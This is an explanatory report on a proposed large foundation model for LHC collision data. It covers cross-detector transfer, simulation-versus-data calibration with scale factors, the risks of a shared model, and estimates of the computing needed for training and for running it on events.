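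In *Scaling Particle-Level Foundation Models on Real Heavy-Ion Collision Data*, Gonçalves, Flek and Schott (2026) pretrained models on 75.5 million lead collisions that CMS recorded in 2010. They believe theirs is the first foundation model of this kind to learn directly from recorded heavy-ion collisions. The pretraining task, masked particle modelling, needs no simulation labels.

They compare several types of network at different sizes, including some developed for language and some pretrained on proton collisions. They then test them on three tasks:

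- identifying particles
- separating real jets from chance groups of unrelated particles
- correcting jet energies

The second task resembles a problem in proton collisions, where stray particles from pile-up can also form what looks like a jet. Pile-up collisions are spread along the beam, so tracking can separate many of their particles, but a lead collision happens at one point.

Gonçalves and colleagues presented the work in Vienna in September 2026. Their abstract gives no performance figures, so the work shows that pretraining on this much recorded data is feasible, but not yet how much it helps. The model also takes in particles that CMS had already reconstructed, so it learns from the output of particle flow, including any mistakes in that output.

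### What would a model need to work across experiments?

Duncombe reports that Flare could work across experiments. This would be easier for an object-level model, because a 50 GeV electron means much the same in ATLAS and CMS, even though it leaves quite different signals in the two detectors. CMS measures its energy in a single layer of crystals, while ATLAS uses lead plates in liquid argon and reads out the shower at several depths.

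The trackers differ too. The transverse momentum of a charged particle, in GeV, is

p_T = 0.3 B R

where B is the magnetic field in teslas and R is the radius of the particle's curved path in metres. The field is 2 teslas in the ATLAS tracker and 3.8 in CMS. A track with a radius of 17 metres therefore means about 10 GeV in ATLAS and 19 GeV in CMS. A model that received only the positions of the hits, without knowing which detector they came from, could not tell these apart.

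Flare's developers could handle this by giving the model each sensor's position and type along with the magnetic field. They could also give each experiment its own input network to convert its signals to a common form for a shared central network, much as Pierini proposed in 2025. Either way, the model would need training data from both detectors and separate calibration for each.

*Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), a review of a neighbouring field, considers specialised foundation models more plausible than universal ones. It argues that a model of heavy-ion events should include information such as which particles the detector can record, because a large model without it may become a "powerful interpolator of simulation artifacts".

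#### Evidence of transfer between detectors

The most relevant test is again of MLPF. Mokhtar, Pata and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning machine-learned particle-flow reconstruction for new detector geometries in future colliders*, pretrained it on about 22 million simulated events in a detector called CLICdet and then fine-tuned it for CLD. The two detectors differ in several ways:

| | CLICdet | CLD |
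|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | 4 teslas | 2 teslas |
| Outer radius of the tracker | 1.5 m | 2.1 m |
| Thickness of the central hadron calorimeter | 1.59 m | 1.17 m |

After fine-tuning on 100,000 CLD events, MLPF measured jets and missing momentum about as well as the conventional particle-flow software. A network trained from scratch needed at least a million events to do the same. With 100,000 events each, the pretrained network's jet resolution was 30% better. Conventional particle flow has hundreds of settings that depend on the detector, so even partial transfer could save physicists a lot of work.

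MLPF still needed fine-tuning to transfer well. Fine-tuning reduced its loss on CLD events from 13.8 to 3.8, and as few as 100 events made a large difference. After training on 4 million CLD events, both networks performed equally well, so pretraining no longer gave an advantage.

More pretraining data also helped. Mokhtar and colleagues repeated the test with a network pretrained on only 1 million events. It matched the original when they fine-tuned both on 100 CLD events, but did clearly worse with 1,000 or more.

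ATLAS and CMS would be a harder test. CLICdet and CLD are closely related designs with the same calorimeter materials, and physicists simulated them with largely the same software. Both studies used electron–positron collisions without pile-up. Fine-tuning produced a second version of MLPF for the second detector, and Mokhtar and colleagues did not test whether that version still worked on the first. If Flare followed this approach, ATLAS and CMS would each have their own version of the same original model.

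That could still be worthwhile, especially if training on one detector reduced the amount of detailed simulation needed for the other. The team could test this by passing the same generated collisions through the ATLAS and CMS simulations. Only the detector signals would differ, so physicists could measure how much a model trained on one experiment helps with the other.

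## Can a model trained on simulation be trusted on real data?

Nearly all results for foundation models in collider physics come from simulated collisions. EveNet's search for the upsilon is one of the few exceptions. A model that performs well in simulation can do worse on real collisions, so physicists measure its performance on recorded data and correct for the difference. They could do the same for Flare, but the usual methods suit taggers that classify one jet at a time and would be harder to apply to a model that processed whole events and supplied its output to every analysis.

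### Where simulation departs from reality

Elsharkawy and colleagues describe the accuracy of simulation programs such as PYTHIA and GEANT4 as "likely unrivaled among scientific domains". But every stage of the simulation still introduces errors.

One source is hadronisation, the process that turns quarks and gluons into hadrons. The force between quarks is too strong here for the usual approximations, so event generators rely on models with adjustable settings. PYTHIA treats the force as a string that stretches and breaks, while another generator, HERWIG, groups quarks and gluons into clusters that decay. Physicists tune both generators to measurements, but the simulated jets still differ in detail.

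Calorimeter showers are also hard to simulate because each one involves many secondary particles. ATLAS checks the simulation by comparing the energy each isolated charged particle leaves in the calorimeter with its momentum in the tracker. If the average ratio of energy to momentum differs between real and simulated particles, the simulated energy scale is off.

The detector also changes over time. Radiation damages its sensors, modules fail and parts shift slightly, so a simulation that matched the detector one year may not match it the next. Physicists also don't know exactly how much material is in the tracker, and that amount affects how many particles they expect to lose there.

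ATLAS matches simulated pile-up to real data by weighting each simulated event so that the average number of collisions per crossing has the same distribution in both. This corrects the number of extra collisions, but not errors in what each one contains.

Some errors in the simulation are large. *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* compares real and simulated counts of "non-prompt" electrons, which do not come from the decay of a W or Z boson. In one range of momentum, the 2022 data contained 5.5 times as many as the simulation. Events with these electrons made up only about one in a thousand of those selected, so the effect on that measurement was small. The same error could matter much more in a search for a rare process with electrons.

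### Why a better network may be more exposed

A network trained on simulation learns any difference that separates the labels, whether or not the difference exists in nature. Suppose a pattern of soft photons appears in 20% of simulated b jets and 2% of simulated light jets. The network will treat the pattern as ten times as likely in a b jet. If the shares in real data are 10% and 5%, the correct factor is two, and the tagger will accept more light jets and fewer b jets than the simulation predicts. A tagger that used only the secondary vertex would not have this problem, because it would ignore the photons.

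ATLAS looked for this effect in *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024). It trained six top taggers on ordinary simulation, then tested them on altered versions with some tracks removed, the calorimeter energies shifted or the hadronisation model changed. The most accurate taggers were also the most sensitive to these changes.

At 50% efficiency, ParticleNet had a background rejection of 156, compared with 47 for a network that used 15 summary quantities and 24 for an "energy flow network", whose design makes it insensitive to soft particles. ParticleNet's performance varied much more than the energy flow network's when ATLAS changed the hadronisation model. Soft particles probably help ParticleNet recognise top quarks, but the simulation describes them less reliably.

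The trade-off is not inevitable, though. In *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS*, ATLAS found that data and simulation agreed about as well for GN2 as for its much weaker predecessor, DL1d.

The effect also depends on the task. *Modern jet flavour tagging in hadronic Z decays with archived ALEPH data* (2026) applies a new classifier to collisions from ALEPH, an experiment at CERN's earlier electron–positron collider. The simulation incorrectly models the numbers of photons and neutral hadrons per jet and the energy that charged particles lose in the tracking chamber. These errors hardly affect the classifier's scores for b and c jets, but they do affect its score for strange-quark jets, which depends mainly on those quantities. Good agreement on b tagging would therefore be weak evidence that Flare's other outputs were reliable.

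### How a scale factor works

Suppose the simulation predicts that a tagger finds 80% of b jets. To check this, physicists need a control sample, which is a set of real jets whose type they can establish without the tagger. They select 10,000 jets from events that look like top-quark pairs and estimate that 9,000 are b jets. The tagger accepts 6,850 of the 10,000. If it mistags 1% of the other 1,000 jets, ten of those it accepted are mistakes, so its real efficiency is

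ε_data = (6,850 − 10)/9,000 = 0.76

The scale factor is the ratio of the two efficiencies:

SF = ε_data/ε_simulation = 0.76/0.80 = 0.95

In later analyses, each simulated b jet that passes the tagger counts as 0.95 of a jet.

The scale factor is only as accurate as the estimate of 9,000 b jets. If the true number were 2% lower, the efficiency and the scale factor would both be about 2% higher. A reasonable result would be 0.95 ± 0.02, which also includes a smaller uncertainty from chance.

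Now suppose physicists want to know how often a process with two b jets occurs. In 100 days of data they find 6,776 events with two b tags, of which they expect 1,000 to be background. If the other selections lose no events, the number of signal events before tagging was

N = (6,776 − 1,000)/(0.80 × 0.95)² = 10,000

This is a rate of 100 a day. Without the scale factor, the answer would have been about 90.

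Both jets use the same scale factor, so an error in it counts twice. Its relative uncertainty of 2.1% becomes 4.2% on the rate, or 4.2 events a day. Chance variation in the 6,776 events contributes an uncertainty of 1.4 events a day. The two are independent, so the total is √(4.2² + 1.4²) = 4.4 events a day. Ten times as much data would reduce this only to 4.2 unless physicists also improved the scale factor. An analysis with four b tags, such as a search for Higgs pairs, would have an uncertainty of 8.4% from the scale factor alone.

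*A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* calls scale factors the "gold standard" for uncertainties in jet tagging. Nearly every ATLAS and CMS analysis that relies on jet tagging uses them, and their uncertainties are often among the largest in the result.

### What a real calibration involves

ATLAS calibrated GN2 with top-quark pairs from 2022 and 2023. A top quark nearly always decays to a b quark and a W boson, so ATLAS chose events with one electron, one muon of opposite charge and exactly two jets. In its main sample, only about 58% of the events contained two real b jets. ATLAS estimated the rest from three other samples, in which a jet and its paired lepton had too high a combined mass to have come from one top quark. It then used a fit to 390 event counts to estimate 20 b-tagging efficiencies and 40 corrections to the mix of jet types.

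The scale factors ranged from 0.9 to 1.3, depending on the jet's momentum and GN2 score. A separate calibration for light jets that GN2 mistook for b jets gave factors of 1.3 to 1.5 in most score ranges. At a factor of 1.4, a background with two mistagged light jets would be about twice as large as the simulation predicts.

The table shows the main uncertainties on the efficiency for jets with transverse momenta of 60–140 GeV.

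| Source of uncertainty | The 65% of b jets with the highest scores | The 10% with the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Simulation of top-quark pairs | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Simulation of single top quarks | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Number of recorded events | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Total, including smaller sources | 0.9% | 7.8% |

Even this measurement on real data depends on simulation, which adds more uncertainty than the limited number of events does. At low momentum, the total uncertainty reaches 25% for the jets with the lowest scores.

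A better tagger can be harder to calibrate. GN2 mistags so few c jets that ATLAS had to revise its method for measuring their scale factors, according to *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* (2026). Physicists also need many scale factors for each tagger. *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025) describes separate factors for quark and gluon jets in each range of momentum and direction and at each level of strictness.

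These factors correct only a yes/no decision at a fixed threshold. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) describes an alternative developed by ATLAS that adjusts the full set of probabilities a tagger produces. It uses optimal transport, which finds the smallest overall shift that makes the distribution of simulated outputs for b jets match the real one. At CERN's AI workshop in September 2025, Davide Valsecchi proposed related methods for jets, taus and leptons in CMS.

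With calibration, a tagger can learn a false pattern without making a measurement wrong. The tagger will be less powerful than it seemed in simulation, but physicists will know its real efficiency. Calibration requires a suitable control sample, and none exists for undiscovered particles, so searches for them must rely on simulation or on similar known jets.

### What changes if one model feeds every analysis?

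If an event-level Flare became the starting point of every analysis, as Pierini suggested to Duncombe, any error in the model could affect all of them. Suppose ten analyses measure the same quantity, each with an uncertainty of 4%. If their errors are independent, the average has an uncertainty of 4%/√10, or about 1.3%, but if the whole 4% comes from the model they share, averaging does not reduce it.

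Agreement between experiments is also less convincing if they share errors. In 2012, ATLAS and CMS could confirm each other's discovery of the Higgs boson because they had different detectors and mostly different reconstruction software. If both used versions of Flare with the same pretraining, a flaw in that pretraining could produce the same false result in both experiments.

#### Calibrating an event-level model

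An event-level model might also undermine the usual calibration method. ATLAS corrects its simulation assuming that a scale factor is the same for every physics process. This is plausible when a tagger uses only the jet. But an event-level model could use an electron and a muon elsewhere in the event as evidence of two top quarks, and so assign the jets a higher probability of being b jets. The scale factor would then depend partly on how well the simulation describes the rest of the event, so a factor measured in top-quark events might be wrong for a Higgs boson produced with a Z boson.

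The control sample would also be less independent. Physicists need to identify its jets without the tagger, and they now use the leptons in the event to do so. If Flare reconstructed both the leptons and the jets, its errors on the two could be related. Flare's developers could reduce this problem by basing some outputs on only one jet's information, but they would lose some of the benefit of processing the whole event. Alternatively, experiments could measure scale factors in several processes and include any disagreement in the uncertainty.

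Pierini wants a general representation of each event, but physicists can't calibrate it directly because its numbers have no known true values to compare them with. They would have to calibrate each result that an analysis derived from it, such as a jet's type or the mass of a Higgs candidate. Two analyses that fine-tuned Flare differently would need separate calibrations.

#### Recalibration after retraining

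A new version of Flare would need new calibrations, even if its average performance barely changed, because individual jets could receive different scores. ATLAS already calls scale-factor measurements a "significant bottleneck" because physicists have to repeat them for each algorithm. Retraining Flare to improve one task could mean repeating them for all the others.

The experiments could limit the work by keeping one version of Flare for a whole data-taking period and fine-tuning only small networks attached to it. But physicists would then have to wait longer for improvements, or reprocess old data with each new version. One shared model might reduce the total calibration needed if it replaced many separate tools and if analyses used its standard outputs.

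### Can training reduce the dependence on simulation?

Physicists have tried several ways to make networks less sensitive to errors in simulation. None removes the need for calibration, but a less sensitive network should need smaller corrections, which usually introduce less error.

#### Training on several simulations

A network trained on jets from both PYTHIA and HERWIG is less likely to rely on a pattern that only one of them produces. RS3L applies the same idea by varying the simulation of a single jet. The improvement depends on how different the simulations are. *Transfer Learning Across Fast- and Full-Simulation Domains in High-Energy Physics* (2026) found only small differences between two fast simulations in a test of quark–gluon tagging, because the simulations differed mainly in detector resolution and reconstruction. Adding a second simulation that differs mainly in those ways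 would probably do little to protect a network from errors in hadronisation, and adding more simulations would not help with an error that all of them share.

CERN could apply this remedy to Flare and still train it on simulated collisions, as planned. CERN has not said which generators it will use or whether it will vary their settings.

#### Pretraining on recorded data

Wuchterl's 2025 proposal relied on unlabelled jets to avoid bias from simulation. CERN has mentioned only simulated collisions for Flare, and if the model is trained on nothing else, it would lack this possible safeguard against that bias.

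Hallin (2025), in the review *Foundation models for high-energy physics*, writes that nobody yet knows whether pretraining on simulation harms a model that could have learned from real data. Hallin points out that a method that needs no labels or simulation can use both simulated and recorded collisions, whereas one that depends on simulation can't use recorded ones.

In *Aspen Open Jets*, Amram and colleagues pretrained OmniJet-α on jets recorded by CMS, mostly from light quarks and gluons. This helped it learn to generate simulated top-quark jets, even though they differ greatly from those it was pretrained on. But Flare would have to transfer what it learned in the opposite direction, from simulation to real data.

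*RINO* (2025) tests the approach more directly, using two simulated datasets so that the correct answers are known for both. JetClass stands in for real data and JetNet for simulation. The researchers pretrained a network on unlabelled ordinary jets from JetClass, fine-tuned it to recognise top quarks with labels from JetNet, and tested it on JetClass, where it outperformed a network trained only on JetNet. This is encouraging, but the differences between two simulations may not resemble those between simulation and reality.

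Recorded data is also biased, because it contains mostly common processes and only events that passed the trigger. *Open LHC Monte Carlo Event Generation* (2026) therefore recommends including varied simulations in pretraining, some of them showing possible signs of new physics. A mixture of recorded and simulated collisions, like the one used for OmniLearned, seems a better choice for Flare than either alone.

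In a few cases, physicists can get labels from data. At the CERN workshop, Stefano Camarda proposed training a muon identifier on recorded muon pairs with a combined mass near the Z boson's. Pairs with opposite charges are mostly real muons, while pairs with the same charge supply misidentified muons, which simulation describes less accurately. Camarda expected pure samples of misidentified electrons and b jets to be harder to collect.

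#### Adapting a network to real data

CMS already uses a method called domain adaptation in DeepTau, its tau tagger. Version 2.1 learned only from simulation, and its results for real and simulated events diverged at high scores, the range physicists most want to use. CMS kept the poorly simulated inputs because they still help to identify taus, and it added recorded collisions to the training of version 2.5, as described in *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* (2025).

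The network has two outputs. One identifies the tau candidate, and the other tries to tell whether the event is real or simulated. In the usual form of this method, training adjusts the layers that both outputs share to minimise

L = L_identification − λ L_domain

L_identification is the error in identifying the candidate, L_domain is the error in telling real from simulated events, and λ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, training adjusts the shared layers to increase L_domain, while it adjusts the second output to reduce it. The shared layers therefore learn to discard combinations of inputs that differ between data and simulation, unless those combinations are very useful for finding taus.

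The method reduced the disagreement in a tool that CMS uses on real data, which makes it the best-tested of these remedies. Its main difficulty is finding recorded events with enough real taus. If the real sample contained fewer taus than the simulated one, the network could tell the samples apart by identifying taus, and training would penalise it for doing so, even though identifying taus is its purpose. Flare's developers would have to find suitable samples for many kinds of particle at once, or apply the method separately when they fine-tuned the model for each task.

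#### Estimating uncertainty

A network can also estimate the uncertainty of each answer. A Bayesian neural network, for example, allows a range of values for each parameter, and the spread of the resulting answers indicates the uncertainty. Tancredi Carli told the CERN workshop that ATLAS had used such a network to calibrate energy deposits in the calorimeter but had not yet applied it to real data.

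Estimates of this kind help find jets that a model has measured poorly. But a model trained only on simulation can be confident and wrong, because its training contains no information about where the simulation fails. The altered simulations that ATLAS used to compare top taggers address this problem more directly. Physicists could run Flare on them without retraining it and see which outputs changed. If Flare started from hits, they would need to alter the hits themselves, for example by removing some or shifting whole detector modules.

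### Is a shared model riskier than shared software?

*Foundation Models for Science* (2026), SCOPE's summary of a discussion at a conference in Paris in March 2026, reports a warning from Gregor Kasieczka, a physicist at the University of Hamburg who helped develop OmniJet-α. He said that if everyone uses the same foundation models, the models' failures could be correlated across the scientific community. Using a variety of models would be a safeguard.

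One reply is that physicists already depend on shared tools. ATLAS and CMS both simulate their detectors with GEANT4 and generate many of their collisions with PYTHIA, so an error in either program could affect both experiments. But heavy use helps expose errors, and a well-tested shared tool may be safer than dozens of private ones that few people have checked. Kasieczka doesn't oppose sharing, and compared foundation models to CERN or a large radio telescope, which a whole community has to build together.

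But physicists can compare these shared tools with other programs. ATLAS has a new transformer that distinguishes leptons produced directly in W or Z decays from those produced inside jets. *Development and performance of a transformer-based lepton isolation algorithm* (2026) reports that the largest uncertainty in the transformer's calibration comes from the difference between PYTHIA and another generator, SHERPA. Physicists could not have estimated the uncertainty this way with only one generator. They can also test a single part of GEANT4, such as how pions interact with steel, whereas what a neural network learns is spread across its parameters.

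The comparison with GEANT4 therefore supports sharing Flare among the experiments only if they keep an independent alternative. Conventional particle flow or a smaller network such as MLPF could process a sample of the same events, and physicists could investigate any differences in the results. This would take extra computing and staff time and reduce the savings from replacing the existing software.

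### What would a collaboration need before approving it?

ATLAS and CMS would probably begin by running Flare alongside their existing software on recorded events, as CMS did with MLPF. They would then need calibrations for each particle type and tests in different detector conditions.

Physicists would need a way to trace the cause of a fault, such as a shift in the measured mass of the Z boson after an update. This would be much easier if Flare also predicted tracks and clusters as intermediate steps. They would not need to understand every parameter, since they already use taggers with millions of parameters.

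Reproducibility could be a bigger obstacle. SCOPE's panel agreed that scientific conclusions are unreliable if developers release a foundation model without tools to audit it, track its versions and test how much results depend on the choice of model. ATLAS trained each network in its study of top taggers ten times from different random starting points, and included the resulting variation in its uncertainties. Repeating this for a model the size of GPT-3 would be extremely expensive, so the experiments might have to rely on a single training run or estimate the variation from smaller versions.

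The LHC collaborations would also need permanent access to the exact weights used for each result, along with the code and a record of the training data. Physicists are still analysing ALEPH's collisions more than 25 years after the experiment stopped recording them. An LHC experiment could not safely base its results on a model available only through a company's online service, because the company might change or withdraw it. CERN and Mistral could remove this concern by guaranteeing the collaborations their own copies, even if they did not publish the weights.

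## How much computing would training and running it take?

CERN and Mistral have published no computing estimates for Flare, but rough ones are possible from Pierini's two figures, a complexity like GPT-3's and 1–10 trillion tokens. The estimates here take "complexity" to mean 175 billion parameters. They suggest that Mistral could train such a model in a few weeks or months. Running it on every event an experiment stores at the HL-LHC would be much harder, requiring tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs).

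### How many collisions fit into the token budget?

The answer depends on what counts as a token. The table uses round numbers for each option.

| One token is | Tokens per event | Events in 1 trillion tokens | Events in 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| a particle from the main collision | 200 | 5 billion | 50 billion |
| any reconstructed particle, including pile-up | 2,000 | 500 million | 5 billion |
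| a track or calorimeter cluster | 5,000 | 200 million | 2 billion |
| a hit in the tracker at the HL-LHC | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 million |

*A heterogeneous and vectorized sequence for the HL-LHC full tracking reconstruction* (Vourliotis, 2026) gives the approximate number of hits for CMS used in the last row. CERN plans to train on billions of collisions, so training directly on hits would exceed even the largest budget. Flare could still start from hits if a smaller network first condensed them into a few thousand tokens, as Mistral's crash model does with the points of a car.

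### Training

A standard rule for the number of operations in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters during training takes about twice as much computing as that, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the total as 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

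Training Flare on 1 trillion tokens would take 6 × 175 billion × 1 trillion = 1.05 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as GPT-3 took. A high-end GPU such as Nvidia's H100 can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ training operations a second, so the run would take about 30,000 GPU-days. With 10 trillion tokens, it would take about 300,000.

The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which typically account for less than 10% of the total computing in language models. That figure would still be roughly right for Flare with 5,000 tokens per event. With 100,000 hits per event, attention in a network laid out like GPT-3 would take more computing than everything else combined, unless the designers restricted the comparisons as HEPTv2's did.

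At an assumed price of 2.50 Swiss francs per GPU-hour, the smaller run would cost about 1.8 million francs and the larger one 18 million. CERN hoped to have about 4 million francs a year for all its AI work. The smaller run would use roughly 900 megawatt-hours of electricity if each GPU, with its share of the servers and cooling, drew 1.2 kilowatts. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimates that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, on less efficient chips. These cost and electricity figures each cover one successful run, but developers normally train many smaller versions first and sometimes have to repeat a run.

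#### Who has enough GPUs?

The largest version of Wuchterl's 2025 request, 100 GPUs for six months a year over three years, would provide about 55,000 GPU-days. That would be enough for one training run with 1 trillion tokens, which would take ten months on all 100 GPUs. A run with 10 trillion tokens would need more than five times as many GPU-days as the request would provide.

Mistral has much more computing power. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained its latest flagship model for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. At the H100's speed, 4,000 GPUs could train Flare in 8 days on 1 trillion tokens or 11 weeks on 10 trillion, and Blackwell chips are considerably faster. But Mistral also needs these GPUs for its commercial models, and it has not said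 how long Flare could use them.

CERN's own computing capacity is mainly in CPUs, which suit simulation and conventional reconstruction. CMS has had GPUs in its trigger farm since 2022, but they are small cards, poorly suited to training a model of this size.

### Producing the simulated collisions

Producing the training data could take more computing time than training the model. The ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS HL-LHC Computing Conceptual Design Report* (2020) lists the computing each step needs in HS06-seconds. HS06 is a benchmark score for processors, and a typical core at CERN scores about 10, according to the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025). A step that needs 1,000 HS06-seconds therefore takes one core about 100 seconds.

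| Step, with 200 pile-up collisions | Full simulation | Fast simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the collision | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Simulating the detector | 5,684 | 1,137 |
| Adding pile-up and the detector's electronics | 202 | 202 |
| Total per event, in HS06-seconds | about 6,900 | about 2,300 |
| Total for 5 billion events, in core-years | about 109,000 | about 37,000 |

For comparison, the current ATLAS trigger farm has around 60,000 cores, according to *The ATLAS Trigger System* (2026). The farm would need almost two years to produce 5 billion fully simulated events.

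ATLAS has reduced the computing needed for simulation since 2020. *The ATLAS Monte Carlo detector simulation for Run 3 at the LHC* (2024) reports that full simulation now takes half as much processor time. If the same gain applied to the HL-LHC detector, the total for 5 billion events would fall to about 64,000 core-years. Fast simulation replaces the detailed calculation of calorimeter showers with a simpler model, and the latest version is 3 to 15 times faster than full simulation, according to CERN Courier's *ATLAS turbocharges event simulation*. Training Flare on fast simulation would save a lot of computing, but Flare might learn the simplifications as if they were real features of the detector.

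Some of this computing might not be extra, because the experiments need simulated events anyway. ATLAS expects to record 70 billion events in a full year at the HL-LHC and to simulate about 2.5 times as many. Five billion events would be less than 3% of that year's simulation. But ATLAS and CMS would have to agree to share their simulations, and the ones they already have from earlier runs are of the old detectors.

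### Running the model on stored events

Using a trained network takes only two operations per parameter per token, because its parameters no longer need adjusting. For an event with 5,000 tokens, a model the size of GPT-3 would need 2 × 175 billion × 5,000 = 1.75 × 10¹⁵ operations. At the same speed as before, this would take one GPU about 4.4 seconds, or about 220 times as long as MLPF, the CMS particle-flow network.

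ATLAS plans to store 10,000 events a second at the HL-LHC. To keep up, it would need about 44,000 GPUs, 11 times as many as Mistral used for its flagship model. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes 5,000 tokens per event, which is typical of CMS events from the last run. With three times as much pile-up, an event might have 15,000 tokens and take 13 seconds of GPU time.

ATLAS expects about 7 million seconds of collisions a year, less than a quarter of the time, so it could use fewer GPUs by spreading the work over the whole year. About 9,700 GPUs running continuously could then process a year's recorded events. But ATLAS needs the first results quickly to monitor the detector, and *Track and Vertex Reconstruction with the ATLAS Inner Detector* (2026) explains that CERN's computing centre has to keep pace with incoming data to avoid delays. ATLAS would also have to process its simulated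 events in the same way, which would raise the total to about 34,000 GPUs.

One pass through a year of recorded events would take 3.5 million GPU-days, more than 100 times as much as training the model on 1 trillion tokens. Even if the partners have enough computing to train the model, the experiments may not have enough to run it on a year of data.

#### Compared with conventional reconstruction

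In 2020, the ATLAS Collaboration estimated that its existing software would need 584 HS06-seconds to reconstruct an event with 200 pile-up collisions, or nearly a minute on one core. It aimed to reduce this to 295, or about 30 seconds. Flare takes 4.4 seconds on a high-end GPU, which costs far more than a processor core. At ATLAS's target speed, only about seven cores would be needed to match that rate.

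Tomei (2022), in *The High-Level Trigger for the CMS Phase-2 Upgrade*, expects computing for the CMS trigger to cost less than 1 Swiss franc per HS06 from 2028. At that price, the seven cores would cost less than 70 francs, whereas a GPU like the H100 has typically cost tens of thousands. Electricity, memory and maintenance would change the comparison, but they could hardly make up for a price difference of several hundred times.

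The conventional software is also getting faster. In an early test, ATLAS cut the computing time for tracking in an event with 200 pile-up collisions from 214 to 32 HS06-seconds, though it found somewhat fewer tracks. ATLAS has since adopted a new program for the first step of tracking, which groups a few hits into the starting point of a track. *Deployment of a Graph-Based Track Seeder for the ATLAS Phase-II Tracking Upgrade* (2026) reports that the new program substantially reduces computing time without making the tracks worse.

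### Could it run in the trigger?

The trigger has to process far more events than the experiments store. At the HL-LHC, the CMS processor farm will receive up to 750,000 events a second and keep 7,500 of them. A model the size of GPT-3 would need about 3.3 million GPUs to process all the events the farm receives. It also could not run in the electronics before the farm, because CMS has at most 12.5 microseconds there to decide on each crossing.

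Tomei gives the planned capacity of the CMS farm as 37 million HS06. At 750,000 events a second, that is 49 HS06-seconds per event, or about five seconds on one core. In a CMS test, a simplified version of the trigger software took 5.3 seconds per event on one core of a reference machine. CMS expected the full version to take 50% longer, so it needed to make the software 1.5 to 2 times faster and move much of it to GPUs.

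Physical space is another limit. Bocci (2021) points out in *CMS HLT performance comparison on CPUs and GPUs* that a farm of ordinary processors with the required capacity would not fit in the CMS trigger's data centre, even after allowing for faster software and a 20% annual improvement in hardware performance for the price.

CMS has since made progress with mostly conventional methods. Vourliotis reports that older tracking software used about half of the trigger's computing budget for HL-LHC events, partly because up to 80% of its track starting points were false. In the first stage of the new software, fewer than 10% are false. The total time per event fell by 33% when CMS moved tracking to GPUs. The new software finds about as many tracks as the old software, but fewer of them are false, and it can also find tracks that start up to 60 cm from the beam.

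In the simplified trigger, tracking took about 40% of the time, the new endcap calorimeter 38%, and particle flow only 1.5%. To save any time, Flare would therefore have to replace at least some of the tracking or calorimeter reconstruction. If it started from tracks and clusters, as MLPF does, the trigger would still have to run the two slowest parts first, and Flare would add to the total computing time even if it replaced particle flow completely.

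CERN may also give the trigger more work. In slides for its Next Generation Triggers project, CERN (2024) estimated what it would take to run the full offline reconstruction on 500,000 events a second when the HL-LHC starts, and on 750,000 a second later. Doing so would give the trigger much more accurate information, but would leave even less computing power for a very large model.

### Ways to reduce the cost

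A jet-level Flare would need much less computing to run because a jet has far fewer tokens. A GPT-3-sized model would take about 0.04 seconds to process a jet of 50 particles. If each stored event had five jets worth tagging, ATLAS would need about 2,200 GPUs to keep pace. That is still a lot of hardware for tagging alone, which GN2 does with 2.3 million parameters.

For whole events, using fewer parameters for each token would save the most computing. The table compares four sizes under the same rules as before.

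| Size of model | Parameters used per token | GPU-days to train on 10 trillion tokens | Seconds per event | GPUs for 10,000 events a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300,000 | 4.4 | 44,000 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 85,000 | 1.2 | 12,000 |
| Estimate from b-tagging studies | 2.6 billion | 4,500 | 0.07 | 650 |
| Largest OmniLearned model | 423 million | 730 | 0.01 | 110 |

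The figures for the smaller models are too low, because small networks rarely use a GPU fully and attention takes up a larger share of their running time. The same rule gives about 0.1 milliseconds per event for MLPF, but CMS measured about 20.

#### A smaller model

The table's figure of 2.6 billion parameters comes from the ratio of particles to parameters in the ATLAS b-tagging study. Training a model of that size would take about half as much computing as training GPT-3 did, even with 10 trillion tokens. The 100 GPUs in Wuchterl's proposal could finish the run in about six weeks.

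Even by the standards of language models, 1 trillion tokens would be too few to train a network of GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates the best amount for that size at 4.3 trillion or 12 trillion tokens, depending on the method.

#### Sparse activation

A model can also have many parameters but use only a few of them for each token. Its layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small network routes each token to some of them. In Flare, different experts might come to specialise in muons, dense jets or calorimeter showers.

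Mistral already builds its language models this way. Large 4 has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion at a time, and its predecessor, Large 3, uses 41 billion of 675 billion. *UberWeb* (2026) lists another example, Trinity Large, which uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters. Training Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than a GPT-3-sized Flare would need for 1 trillion tokens. If Trinity Large had used all its parameters for every token, training would have taken about 30 times as many operations.

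Sparse models reduce computation but not memory, since all the experts have to be kept in memory. At two bytes per parameter, even 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, more than four H100s can hold. The reduction in computation is too small for the trigger. With 13 billion active parameters, Flare would take about a third of a second per event, and CMS would still need more than 240,000 GPUs.

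#### Distillation

Another option is to use the large model only as a teacher. In distillation, developers train a small network to reproduce a large one's answers. The teacher might give a jet probabilities of 70% for a b jet, 25% for a c jet and 5% for a light jet. The small network learns more from these three numbers than from the label "b jet" because they also show how ambiguous the jet is.

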